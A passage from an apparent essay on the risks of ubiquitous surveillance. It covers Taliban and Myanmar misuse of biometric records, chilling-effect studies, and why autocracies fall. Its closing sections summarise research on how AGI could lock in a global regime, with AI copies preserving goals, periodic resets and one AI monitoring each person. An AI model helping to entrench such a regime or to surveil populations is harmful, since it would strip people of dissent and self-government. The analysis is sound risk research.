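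Human Rights Watch also collected evidence that the Taliban were using biometric data. A former military commander said the Taliban held him for 12 days, scanned his irises and fingerprints with an American device, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. The device found no match. He had also seen men at checkpoints comparing people with lists of former soldiers and police. Judges reported that the Taliban arrested a colleague at a passport office in Bamiyan after his fingerprints helped identify him. Another judge said Taliban members looked for her at her mother's home, whose address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system.

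These accounts make it very likely that the Taliban tried to use biometric data against former officials, but they are weaker evidence of how often it worked. The commander's scan failed, the judges heard about the Bamiyan arrest through a Telegram group, and a neighbour could have told the Taliban where somebody's mother lived. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between mid-August and the end of October 2021, but it did not show that a database was used to find any of them.

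Later reports did not settle whether the Taliban had access to the data. Thompson, in *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, wrote that people with direct knowledge of the systems confirmed that the Taliban had gained access to databases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* was more cautious. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* said that Human Rights Watch had confirmed Taliban control of the police and army biometric systems, which is more than Human Rights Watch had claimed.

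The danger was already visible in 2016 and 2017, when journalists reported that Taliban fighters were stopping buses and using biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces, whom they executed. It is still unclear where the fighters got their data, according to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*. Some Afghans responded to the danger by lying to their own government about their jobs. A deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five judges concealed their profession. This protected them a little, but only in that one database, since a judge could not hide his job from the court that paid him.

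### Rohingya data passed to Myanmar

A hostile government can also obtain records without conquest if another party shares them. After Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, helped Bangladesh register them for a "Smart Card" that they needed. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar data about the refugees so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back.

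Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees. One said he was asked whether Myanmar could have his data but did not think he could refuse and still get his registration card. UNHCR staff admitted they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reported that UNHCR rejected the criticism and said it had clear policies for keeping data safe.

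The known wrong is the lack of free and informed consent. No one has shown that the transfer led to particular attacks, but it cannot be reversed. Rahman, in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once shared. In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected civilians with whom it had shared power and took over whatever data the government held.

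### Testing the remedies

Most of these records were dangerous for three reasons, each of which suggests a remedy. They identified members of a group that a later ruler wanted to find, they linked those people to a current address or a body, and nobody could destroy every copy in time.

The simplest safeguard is to collect less data. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the population register, and in 1978 France restricted the computer storage of data on race, religion, politics and union membership. Seltzer and Anderson call this the ultimate safeguard but raise two objections. The first is that governments also use such data to correct discrimination, and some minority groups want to be counted. The second is that nobody can be sure which facts will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes singled out city dwellers, the educated or even the literate. The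 Dutch case also shows that a conqueror can collect the missing fact himself if the rest of the register is good enough. Doing so would still take him months, which may give people time to escape.

Distributed storage has a mixed record. The Dutch population cards were spread among hundreds of municipalities, but this made little difference because the municipalities all obeyed the same occupiers. In Afghanistan local storage was itself a weakness. American soldiers carried handheld devices around a war zone, and each device could hold several thousand profiles, including those of local people who worked for the United States. A device with 5,000 profiles would expose only 0.2 per cent of the 2.5 million people in the main database, but those profiles could include most of the people the local Taliban commander wanted to find.

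Splitting a registry into pieces held in different places can protect it better than scattering copies, because a new ruler needs to capture only one complete copy but may need all the pieces. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept names in one file and answers in another, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. This protection could survive an invasion if the foreign country stayed free and refused to return the linking file, but it would be impossible under a world government because there would be no foreign country to hold it.

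Planned deletion can work if it happens early enough. The designers could encrypt an archive and arrange to destroy the key, which would take seconds and wouldn't require a bombing raid. They would also have to account for every copy. If ten offices each held one and each had a 95 per cent chance of destroying it in time, the chance that all ten were destroyed would be only about 60 per cent.

Somebody would also have to decide when to destroy the archive. An invasion is easy to recognize, but a government that wins an election and then slowly turns on its opponents may never provide an obvious moment to act, and an official who destroys the archive early would be committing a crime. Making the data easier to destroy also makes it less reliable for preventing catastrophe, because a terrorist who could trigger the deletion might erase the evidence of his own preparations.

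Automatic deletion avoids that decision. If the system erased everything after 30 days, a new ruler would inherit a month of recordings instead of several decades. But a month of video from a camera around somebody's neck would show where they prayed, whom they loved and what they said about the government. Software could search the video for members of any group the ruler named, even if no record listed people's religion or politics. The ruler could also start a new archive on the first day in power if Bostrom's cameras were still running.

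Deletion would still protect people from being punished for what they did years earlier. The Afghan judges had jailed Taliban members under the law of the time, and the Taliban later hunted them for it. A permanent archive would let future rulers judge everybody's past. Somebody born in Berlin in 1910 who lived to 80 would have been ruled by the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic, Hitler, a communist state if they lived in the eastern half of the city, and finally a reunified democracy. A lifelong record of that person would have been safe only if all of those governments could be trusted with it. If an archive passed through ten governments and each had a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all ten were trustworthy would be about 35 per cent.

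## What surveillance does to dissent, inquiry and moral change

Even if no government ever uses a recording against them, people may give up lawful speech, reading or friendships because they think somebody is watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Bostrom concedes that ubiquitous surveillance could have this effect, writing that people who believe everything they say is on the record "might become more guarded and blandly conventional". He adds that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life if people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous.

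That concession begins an argument about humanity's whole future. If people censor themselves, fewer of them will test unpopular opinions or break bad laws. Mistakes in the prevailing morality will then last longer, and if the surveillance never ends, humanity might never correct some of them. This could happen even if nobody seized the system and everyone who ran it was honest.

### Why moral change might depend on privacy

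In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that silence does damage, because an opinion nearly everyone rejects may be true or partly true, and even a false one makes other people remember why they disagree with it. He applied the same reasoning to conduct and wanted "experiments of living", because people cannot judge a way of life that nobody has tried. Mill worried less about the police than about neighbours, whose disapproval he thought harder to escape than the law. Cameras whose recordings only the police could see might add little to that pressure, unless people expected the recordings to leak.

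In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for saying in public what seems safe instead of what one believes. Because others take these statements as evidence of belief, people can hide their disagreement even from those who share it. Suppose 100 people privately oppose a custom. One will say so whatever happens, another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. All 100 will eventually speak. But if cameras make the second person wait until two others have spoken, only the first will speak.

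A slight chilling effect can therefore silence a whole society or do nothing. If ten of the 100 would have spoken whatever happened, the second person's extra caution would have made no difference. Hidden opposition can also surface all at once, and Kuran uses this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone.

The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the messaging service Signal, extended the argument to crime. When he wrote *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), Minnesota had just legalized same-sex marriage, and Colorado and Washington had legalized marijuana. He asked how people could have reached those decisions if the police had always caught every offender, since nobody would have tried marijuana or known a same-sex couple.

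Bostrom's 99 per cent standard for preventive policing would answer Marlinspike's argument if governments kept to it, since few reforms have started with as little as 1 per cent support, though some have come close. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. That July, a Virginia sheriff arrested Richard and Mildred Loving in their bedroom for living together as a married couple, and their case led the Supreme Court to strike down laws against interracial marriage in 1967. Their arrest brought the question to court, so detection alone does not prevent reform. But a system that stopped people before they acted would prevent test cases like theirs.

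### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

Self-censorship is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people did not say or read. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the NSA's surveillance partly because it found the feared effects too speculative. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the surveillance to millions of people at once, so researchers could test for such effects by comparing people's behaviour before and after.

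In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", and drew more than 81 million views in total. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the Snowden leaks and another to the months after, then measured the sudden change between the two lines and any change in slope. He did the same for a comparison set of articles that he did not expect readers to worry about viewing.

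| English Wikipedia articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Fell by over 30% | No significant change |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Fell by just under 25% | Turned from rising to falling |
| The 30 most sensitive | Fell by about 26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security | Fell by 19%, but no significant fall in a corrected model | No significant change |
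| 34 on infrastructure | Fell by 2%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Fell by about 15% | No significant change |

Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that month, so Penney treats only 10 or 11 points of the fall as unexplained by general trends. Even that may be too high, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, and part of the fall could be fading interest in the news. The articles on domestic security are also a weaker comparison than they seem. Penney calls their 19 per cent fall insignificant, but the p value in his table is 0.010, meaning that a change this large would rarely appear by chance. The fall disappeared when he corrected for correlation between one month and the next, while the fall for the terrorism articles remained.

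Another problem is that the article counts came from a website that left out readers on mobile devices. *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2014) reported that these readers made up about a third of Wikipedia's traffic. Penney's figure for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so one fall cannot simply be subtracted from the other. People moving to phones would have lowered the article counts even if they read as much as before. But this should also have affected the articles on infrastructure, which show no sudden fall.

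The evidence for a lasting chill is weaker. It appears only when Penney leaves out the Hamas article, whose readership in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, was about 17 times its usual level. He had good statistical reasons to do so, but the spike shows that a war can affect what people read far more than the fear of surveillance does. His data also stop 14 months after the leaks, and he could not tell whether people had found the same information elsewhere. In his paper, he calls the results "consistent with" a chilling effect. He went further in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), written for Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA, where he said that awareness of surveillance had "resulted in" the fall in readership.

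Penney also asked 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62, on the unlikely side of the scale. Only seven topics scored above 3, and all concerned weapons or attacks. Skipping an article on car bombs does not mean giving up a moral experiment, but citizens may need to read such articles to judge counterterrorism policy.

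Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. Independent raters had first judged how sensitive each term was. Penney puts the fall in sensitive searches at about 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reports that in the United States, searches that might interest the government declined slightly while searches in general kept growing. The blog calls it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped making such searches.

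Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months, but a later version of Marthews and Tucker's paper, quoted by Penney, describes a longer-run effect on users outside the United States. Priceonomics, a data journalism site, reports that users abroad also made fewer personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", while Americans did not. These searches matter more to the argument about moral change than searches about bombs, because they come from people working out how they might live.

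### Informants, activists and AI

The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany. The Stasi's regional offices had some freedom to decide how many informants to recruit, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border could have quite different numbers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compares such counties after reunification. Where there had been more informants per resident, people trusted one another less and were less likely to vote. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment, and fewer were self-employed.

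The comparison across borders rules out many other explanations, though regional officials may have differed in other ways besides how they recruited informants. It is less clear whether cameras would do the same damage. The Stasi used its information to wreck careers and friendships, and its informants were often colleagues or friends. If machines did the watching, people might have less reason to suspect each other. But the microphones in Bostrom's "freedom tags" would record everyone near the wearer, so friends would still be recording each other for the state.

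Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists, for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024). Interviewees described censoring themselves and losing trust in others, which made it harder to organize. The interviews cannot show how common such reactions are in the whole population. Opponents of both governments also risk arrest and violence, so it is hard to separate the fear of being watched from the fear of those consequences. But the interviews reach people whom web traffic data may miss. If reforms start with a few unusually determined people, a 5 per cent fall in overall searches is little evidence of whether those few have given up.

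Automating surveillance may not soften its chilling effect, because people may mind being monitored by software more than by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek told some volunteers that an algorithm was monitoring their work and others that a person was. Those told it was an algorithm felt less in control, complained more and came up with fewer ideas in a brainstorming task. The difference shrank when volunteers thought the monitoring was meant to help them improve. However, the task was short with little at stake, and more complaining isn't evidence of more conformity.

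*AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) examines local governments' purchases of facial recognition in China. Officials bought more of it after unrest. Weather that usually brings protesters onto the streets brought out fewer where officials had already bought a lot. This is good evidence that AI helps governments suppress protest, but it does not show whether people changed their minds, stayed at home out of fear or lost their organizers to the police.

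In October 2025, three American labour unions sued the government over a programme that, they said, used AI to search visa holders' social media for disfavoured opinions. They reported that many members had become quieter online as a result. The unions gathered this evidence for their lawsuit, so it warrants some caution. Their members also feared a specific penalty, the loss of a visa, whereas an honest version of the High-tech Panopticon would not punish people for their opinions.

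### People who approve of surveillance or stop noticing it

A chilling effect depends on what people believe about the system. The economist Catherine Tucker made this point about her own research in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a note published by Wittes (2014). She wrote that the NSA leaks might have changed nothing because most people had limited interest in them. Technical safeguards will therefore reduce the chill only if people trust them. A tag that analysed video on the device and transmitted only alarms would be just as intimidating to somebody who assumed it sent everything.

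Many people approve of being monitored. In *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users and found that 80 per cent approved of systems that rate people's behaviour. Some may have given the answer they thought was safe, the problem Kuran describes. Approval can also depend on what people know. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao found that telling Chinese students that such systems could help the government repress its opponents reduced their support.

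Approving of surveillance doesn't protect people from self-censorship either. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 American participants that the NSA monitors online activity, then showed all of them a Facebook post about air strikes on the Islamic State. The reminder made people who thought the monitoring was justified less willing to express a view they believed was unpopular, but it made little difference to those who thought the monitoring was wrong. The sample was small, and she measured only what people said they would do. Still, if the result is right, a popular surveillance system could chill more speech than an unpopular one.

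The nearest thing to a trial of Bostrom's system took place in Finland, where Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012) reports that most participants had grown used to the devices after six months. But they had also changed their habits, with some hiding from the cameras and some leaving the house to do things they wanted to keep private. Bostrom's system would have required them to wear a camera outside too. The volunteers also knew that the researchers watching had no power to punish them, so the study is weak evidence of how people would adapt to police surveillance.

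### How reformers have succeeded while governments watched

Secrecy can also protect the abuses that reformers oppose. Ku Klux Klan members hid their faces under hoods, and much cruelty happens at home because nobody else can see it. Exposure has sometimes changed people's moral views quickly. In 1963, pictures of the police using dogs and fire hoses on young demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama, helped build support for the Civil Rights Act. In 2020, a teenager used her phone to film a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and the video contradicted the first police account.

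These cases support the free circulation of recordings more than they support state surveillance. The photographers and the teenager could publish what they had, whereas officials who controlled every recording could have kept these secret. Universal monitoring would expose more abuse if victims, courts and journalists had a right to the recordings, but that would also let more people see into private lives.

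Movements have also won while the government kept their leaders under close, hostile surveillance. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones and bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year and the Voting Rights Act the next.

Still, the civil rights movement had some privacy that it badly needed. In 1956, Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the organization could keep them secret, because members whose names had previously become public had lost jobs and faced violence. Under ubiquitous surveillance, Alabama would already have had the names. The FBI also lacked the power to stop every meeting before it began. Historians mostly know about movements that lasted long enough to attract notice, so nobody can count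 the ones that surveillance ended early.

Global institutions might even speed up some kinds of moral change. Bostrom suggests that global governance could calm nationalist hatreds and widen people's sense of solidarity, though he offers this only as a possibility, and surveillance might contribute little to it. Anyone who thinks indifference to foreigners is among the worst mistakes of present-day morality would have to weigh this possible benefit against surveillance's chilling effect on dissent.

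### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

None of the studies measured moral progress. They support the claims that some people censor themselves and that dense informant networks can damage a region for years after the networks are gone. The claim that humanity would stop correcting its moral mistakes is an inference from Mill's and Kuran's reasoning and from historical examples.

A chill could contribute to an existential catastrophe by making people slower to notice danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive disaster with smaller harms that build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The paper is about AI, and it counts mass surveillance and the loss of trust among the smaller harms. A chill on inquiry could conceivably weaken society in a similar way. The topics that Penney's respondents were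 most inclined to avoid included biological weapons, which people must study in order to defend against them. A laboratory worker who expected trouble for asking awkward questions might also keep quiet about a hazard. No one has measured how much this would add to the risk, and officials would probably license the research they considered important.

The other possibility is that a moral mistake never ends. Suppose an unmonitored society has a 50 per cent chance each century of correcting some serious mistake, such as a form of slavery that nearly everyone accepts, and surveillance cuts that chance to 5 per cent. The average wait for a correction then grows from two centuries to twenty. That would be appalling for the victims, but the chance of the mistake lasting 10,000 years would be only about 0.6 per cent. By Ord's test, if humanity then recovered with its prospects intact, the mistake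 would count as a dark age, not an existential catastrophe.

The loss would be permanent only if the chance of correction kept falling. If the chance were 5 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the mistake would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. That could happen if each generation grew up hearing fewer dissenting views than the last, or if software that flags unusual behaviour began flagging smaller eccentricities as the population it learned from became more uniform. But East Germany still had dissidents after forty years of the Stasi, so there is little reason to assume that the decline would continue by itself. A regime that wanted to preserve the mistake could deliberately keep lowering the chance of correction for as long as it stayed in power.

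## Whether a single global regime could last

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted long enough to make a moral mistake permanent. The Communist Party ruled from Moscow for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of such regimes to war, resistance at home and failed succession, and says these forces have kept any oppressive regime from surviving unchanged for more than about a century. A single global regime with ubiquitous surveillance might escape some of these forces.

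### War, resistance and succession

Some of the worst regimes were short-lived because foreign armies overthrew them. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh after less than four. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear, but it could still face civil war if regional commanders had forces of their own. Few rivals could have conquered the Roman Empire between 235 and 284, but its own soldiers installed and killed emperors so often that more than twenty held the throne in that period.

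Popular resistance has often needed help from soldiers or police. On 22 December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled his capital the same day. Ubiquitous surveillance could identify the organizers of a revolt before they gathered a crowd, and autonomous weapons would remain under the regime's control unless somebody reprogrammed them. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information, but that would be hard on devices the government monitors.

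Most dictators have had more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68 per cent of them, popular uprisings 11 per cent and foreign intervention 5 per cent. Few of these governments were totalitarian, but the figures suggest a global ruler would need to watch his generals and the surveillance agency more closely than the public.

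A leader who survives all this will still die, and his successor may not share his aims. But a leader's death seems more likely to soften a dictatorship than to end it. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a party congress. The party still stayed in power until 1991. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office after 1946 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten.

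In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for ruthless true believers, so a revolutionary dictatorship is unlikely to improve until all its founders are dead. North Korea makes it harder to expect improvement even then, because its founder died in 1994 and his son and grandson have kept the system going. One of Caplan's correspondents doubted that hereditary rule reliably produces brutal leaders, since a family offers few candidates and a ruthless man's son will probably be closer to average. In North Korea, however, both hereditary successions have produced brutal leaders.

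Longer lives might prolong a ruler's time in power less than one would expect. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. That is consistent with Svolik's figures, because a ruler who never grows old can still lose power in a coup.

### Caplan's dilemma

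Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, and he fears world government for the same reasons. To stay totalitarian, a regime needs each generation of leaders to hand power to people who still believe in the system. The surest way to produce such people would be to raise them knowing nothing else. But a state with freer and richer rivals needs foreign science, accurate figures about foreign economies and officials who can deal with foreigners. The people who gain this knowledge are the likely future leaders, and they can see that life is better elsewhere. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people abroad were so obviously "richer and happier".

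The regime therefore falls behind its rivals if it isolates its future leaders, but they may dismantle the system once they take power if it educates them properly. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everybody and let science and living standards stagnate without losing ground to another state. This is why Caplan, in his summary on Econlib, treats world government as the political counterpart of any technology that solves the problem of succession.

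A lack of rivals can allow a country to give up weapons, as Japan did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that it almost completely suppressed the use of guns while largely isolated. Its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. One of Caplan's readers offered ancient Egypt as a society that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. But Egypt had some thirty dynasties, as well as civil wars and foreign conquests, so the survival of its civilization is weak evidence that one regime could last.

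China is a harder case for Caplan. Since 1978 it has sent millions of students abroad, including the children of senior officials, and the party still has its monopoly on power. Seeing how foreigners lived seems to have persuaded its leaders to adopt markets but not to give up control. Life in China became much freer than under Mao, as Caplan's argument predicts. So the dilemma may better explain why regimes abandon totalitarian doctrine than why they fall.

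A world government would also have to deal with memories of the past. The first generations under it would remember other ways of living, and later ones might learn about them from old books and films. The regime could destroy these works, but its engineers would need many of the archives that hold them.

### What exit and outside comparison do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with a company, a party or a state can either leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). He thought loyalty made people slower to leave. Exit shows leaders that something is wrong, but it can also weaken voice, because the people most willing to complain are often the first to go.

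East Germany experienced both effects. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, the government used exit to reduce opposition at home, expelling troublesome writers and releasing more than 33,000 political prisoners to West Germany for payment. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman suggested that this helped keep East Germany's opposition weak. Polish dissidents, who had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, built a much stronger movement.

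In 1989, emigration from East Germany (exit) strengthened protest at home (voice). Hungary began taking down the fence on its Austrian border in May, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross freely. More than 25,000 left this way by the end of the month, while thousands of others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague. On 3 October East Germany closed its border with Czechoslovakia, trapping people who had hoped to follow. Six days later about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, many of them chanting that they were staying. The police did not shoot, and the Wall opened a month later. Hirschman thought the mass flight had shocked loyal citizens into speaking up.

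Other governments made this possible. Hungary opened its border, West Germany gave the refugees citizenship, and the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. Under a single global regime, there would be no independent government to do any of these things.

It is less clear that people would protest less if they could not leave. On Hirschman's original reasoning, people who cannot leave have more reason to complain, and a global regime could not send its critics abroad, so removing exit alone might strengthen the opposition. But the regime could imprison its critics, and if ubiquitous surveillance let it detect every meeting, it would prevent people from protesting as well as from leaving.

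Foreign broadcasts are another outside influence, though they don't always weaken a regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not get the signal. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with their own regime. They suggest that people watched it mainly for entertainment, as an escape from dull lives. Losing foreign broadcasts might therefore make a global regime's subjects slightly less content, though it would also give them less to compare their lives with.

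Foreign competition also makes it dangerous for rulers to drive away useful people. Some of the physicists who fled Hitler and Mussolini helped the United States build the atomic bomb. A global regime that mistreated its scientists might still lose their best work, but they could not leave to work for a rival.

### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It treats a regime as continuous while the same kind of group chooses the leaders and makes policy under the same basic rules, so one regime can outlast several leaders. In a 1999 study, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23.

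These are very short lives compared with the thousand years in Caplan's definition of stable totalitarianism. A regime with a 4 per cent chance of falling each year would last 25 years on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about two in a billion billion. If war, resistance and succession each account for a third of the risk, eliminating two of them raises that chance to only about 1.5 in a million. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would have to cut its total yearly risk from 4 per cent to about 0.07 per cent.

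This calculation treats the risk as constant, whereas regimes that survive their first decades are often safer afterwards. It is also based on regimes that all had neighbours and human staff. Still, it shows how hard it is for a regime to last permanently. A regime that had eliminated every known cause of collapse, but still faced a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk from causes it had not thought of, would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

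Tyranny could outlast any particular regime, however. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that when an autocratic regime ended, another autocracy replaced it about half the time. A global surveillance system could pass from one group of tyrants to the next, and each would have a reason to keep it. If every regime lasted 25 years and had a 90 per cent chance of giving way to another tyranny, the tyranny would last 250 years on average. If that chance were 99 per cent, the average would be 2,500 years. But each change of rulers would bring some chance of escape, and the rulers' values might change too.

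### What digital repression has achieved so far

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy stay in control is still *AI-tocracy*, in which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that facial recognition reduced protest in China. They combined records of government contracts with a database of unrest drawn from news reports. To estimate the technology's effect, they relied on the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what officials bought earlier. Comparing protests in places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because officials buy it where they expect trouble.

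They also found that companies with government contracts later developed more software for commercial customers. Caplan's dilemma assumes that tight control makes a country fall behind. But if surveillance contracts help an industry grow, a regime might not have to choose between control and progress, at least in that industry.

Later research suggests that the technology changes how governments rule as well as how many people protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that as Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance, the authorities arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. If a government can find the people most likely to cause trouble, it has less need to keep everyone else content. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) reports that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial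 recognition in years of unrest.

It is harder to tell whether any of this prolongs regimes. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. They also say the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 since. But strong states can afford better surveillance and might have survived without it. Dictatorships may also have lasted longer partly because fewer new ones have formed, and many new ones used to collapse early.

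Surveillance has not ended protest in China. In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in many cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions. The police used phone data to track down some of those who took part. Within weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions, partly because of the protests, but the Communist Party kept its hold on power.

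### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

All of these governments depended on people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove that dependence. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They claim that an institution built on it could feasibly pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, but they do not claim that this is likely.

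To last, a regime would have to preserve its goals. A written constitution contains a few thousand words, and its writers cannot explain how it applies to things they never imagined. A regime with AGI could instead store an artificial mind that had studied its founders' views in detail, and ask it about new cases. Digital storage introduces errors, but keeping several copies and following the majority corrects most of them. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a particular bit wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would also protect against losing them all to a fire or an earthquake.

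The regime would then need AI that acted on those goals. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its designers intend, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime could get by with solving an easier version of the problem. It would not need AI much cleverer than people, and with no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods to check each system.

Even well-designed AI might change its goals as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could frequently reset its systems to a version it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and let them vote. If some argument repeatedly made the copies disagree or abandon their goals, the regime could keep that argument away from them or, in the extreme case, ban philosophy. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*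 observes, religions and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people could copy their central texts unchanged. AI might let rulers copy an entire workforce just as exactly.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that, to remain militarily unbeatable, a global regime would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Its loyal AI systems might far outnumber its human subjects, so it could assign one to watch each person continuously. They estimated in 2022 that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world GDP. The price of computing has historically fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that trend continued, the cost would drop to 1 per cent of that GDP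 in 11 to 37 years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

The founder's death would hardly affect such a regime, because the AI would replace both the heir who must believe in the system and the soldiers who must obey orders. This would resolve Caplan's dilemma more thoroughly than closing the borders, since human leaders would be free to learn anything but have no power to change course.

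Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that a regime could store its goals and fend off challengers, but less confident that it could keep AI faithful to those goals. William MacAskill takes a similar position in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which argues against the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that could make such effects last, though he is not very confident that any of them will happen.

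### Why the regime might fail anyway

Rulers who punish people for bringing bad news hear less of it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but would make losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty instead of competence, and they are less able to prevent disastrous mistakes. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

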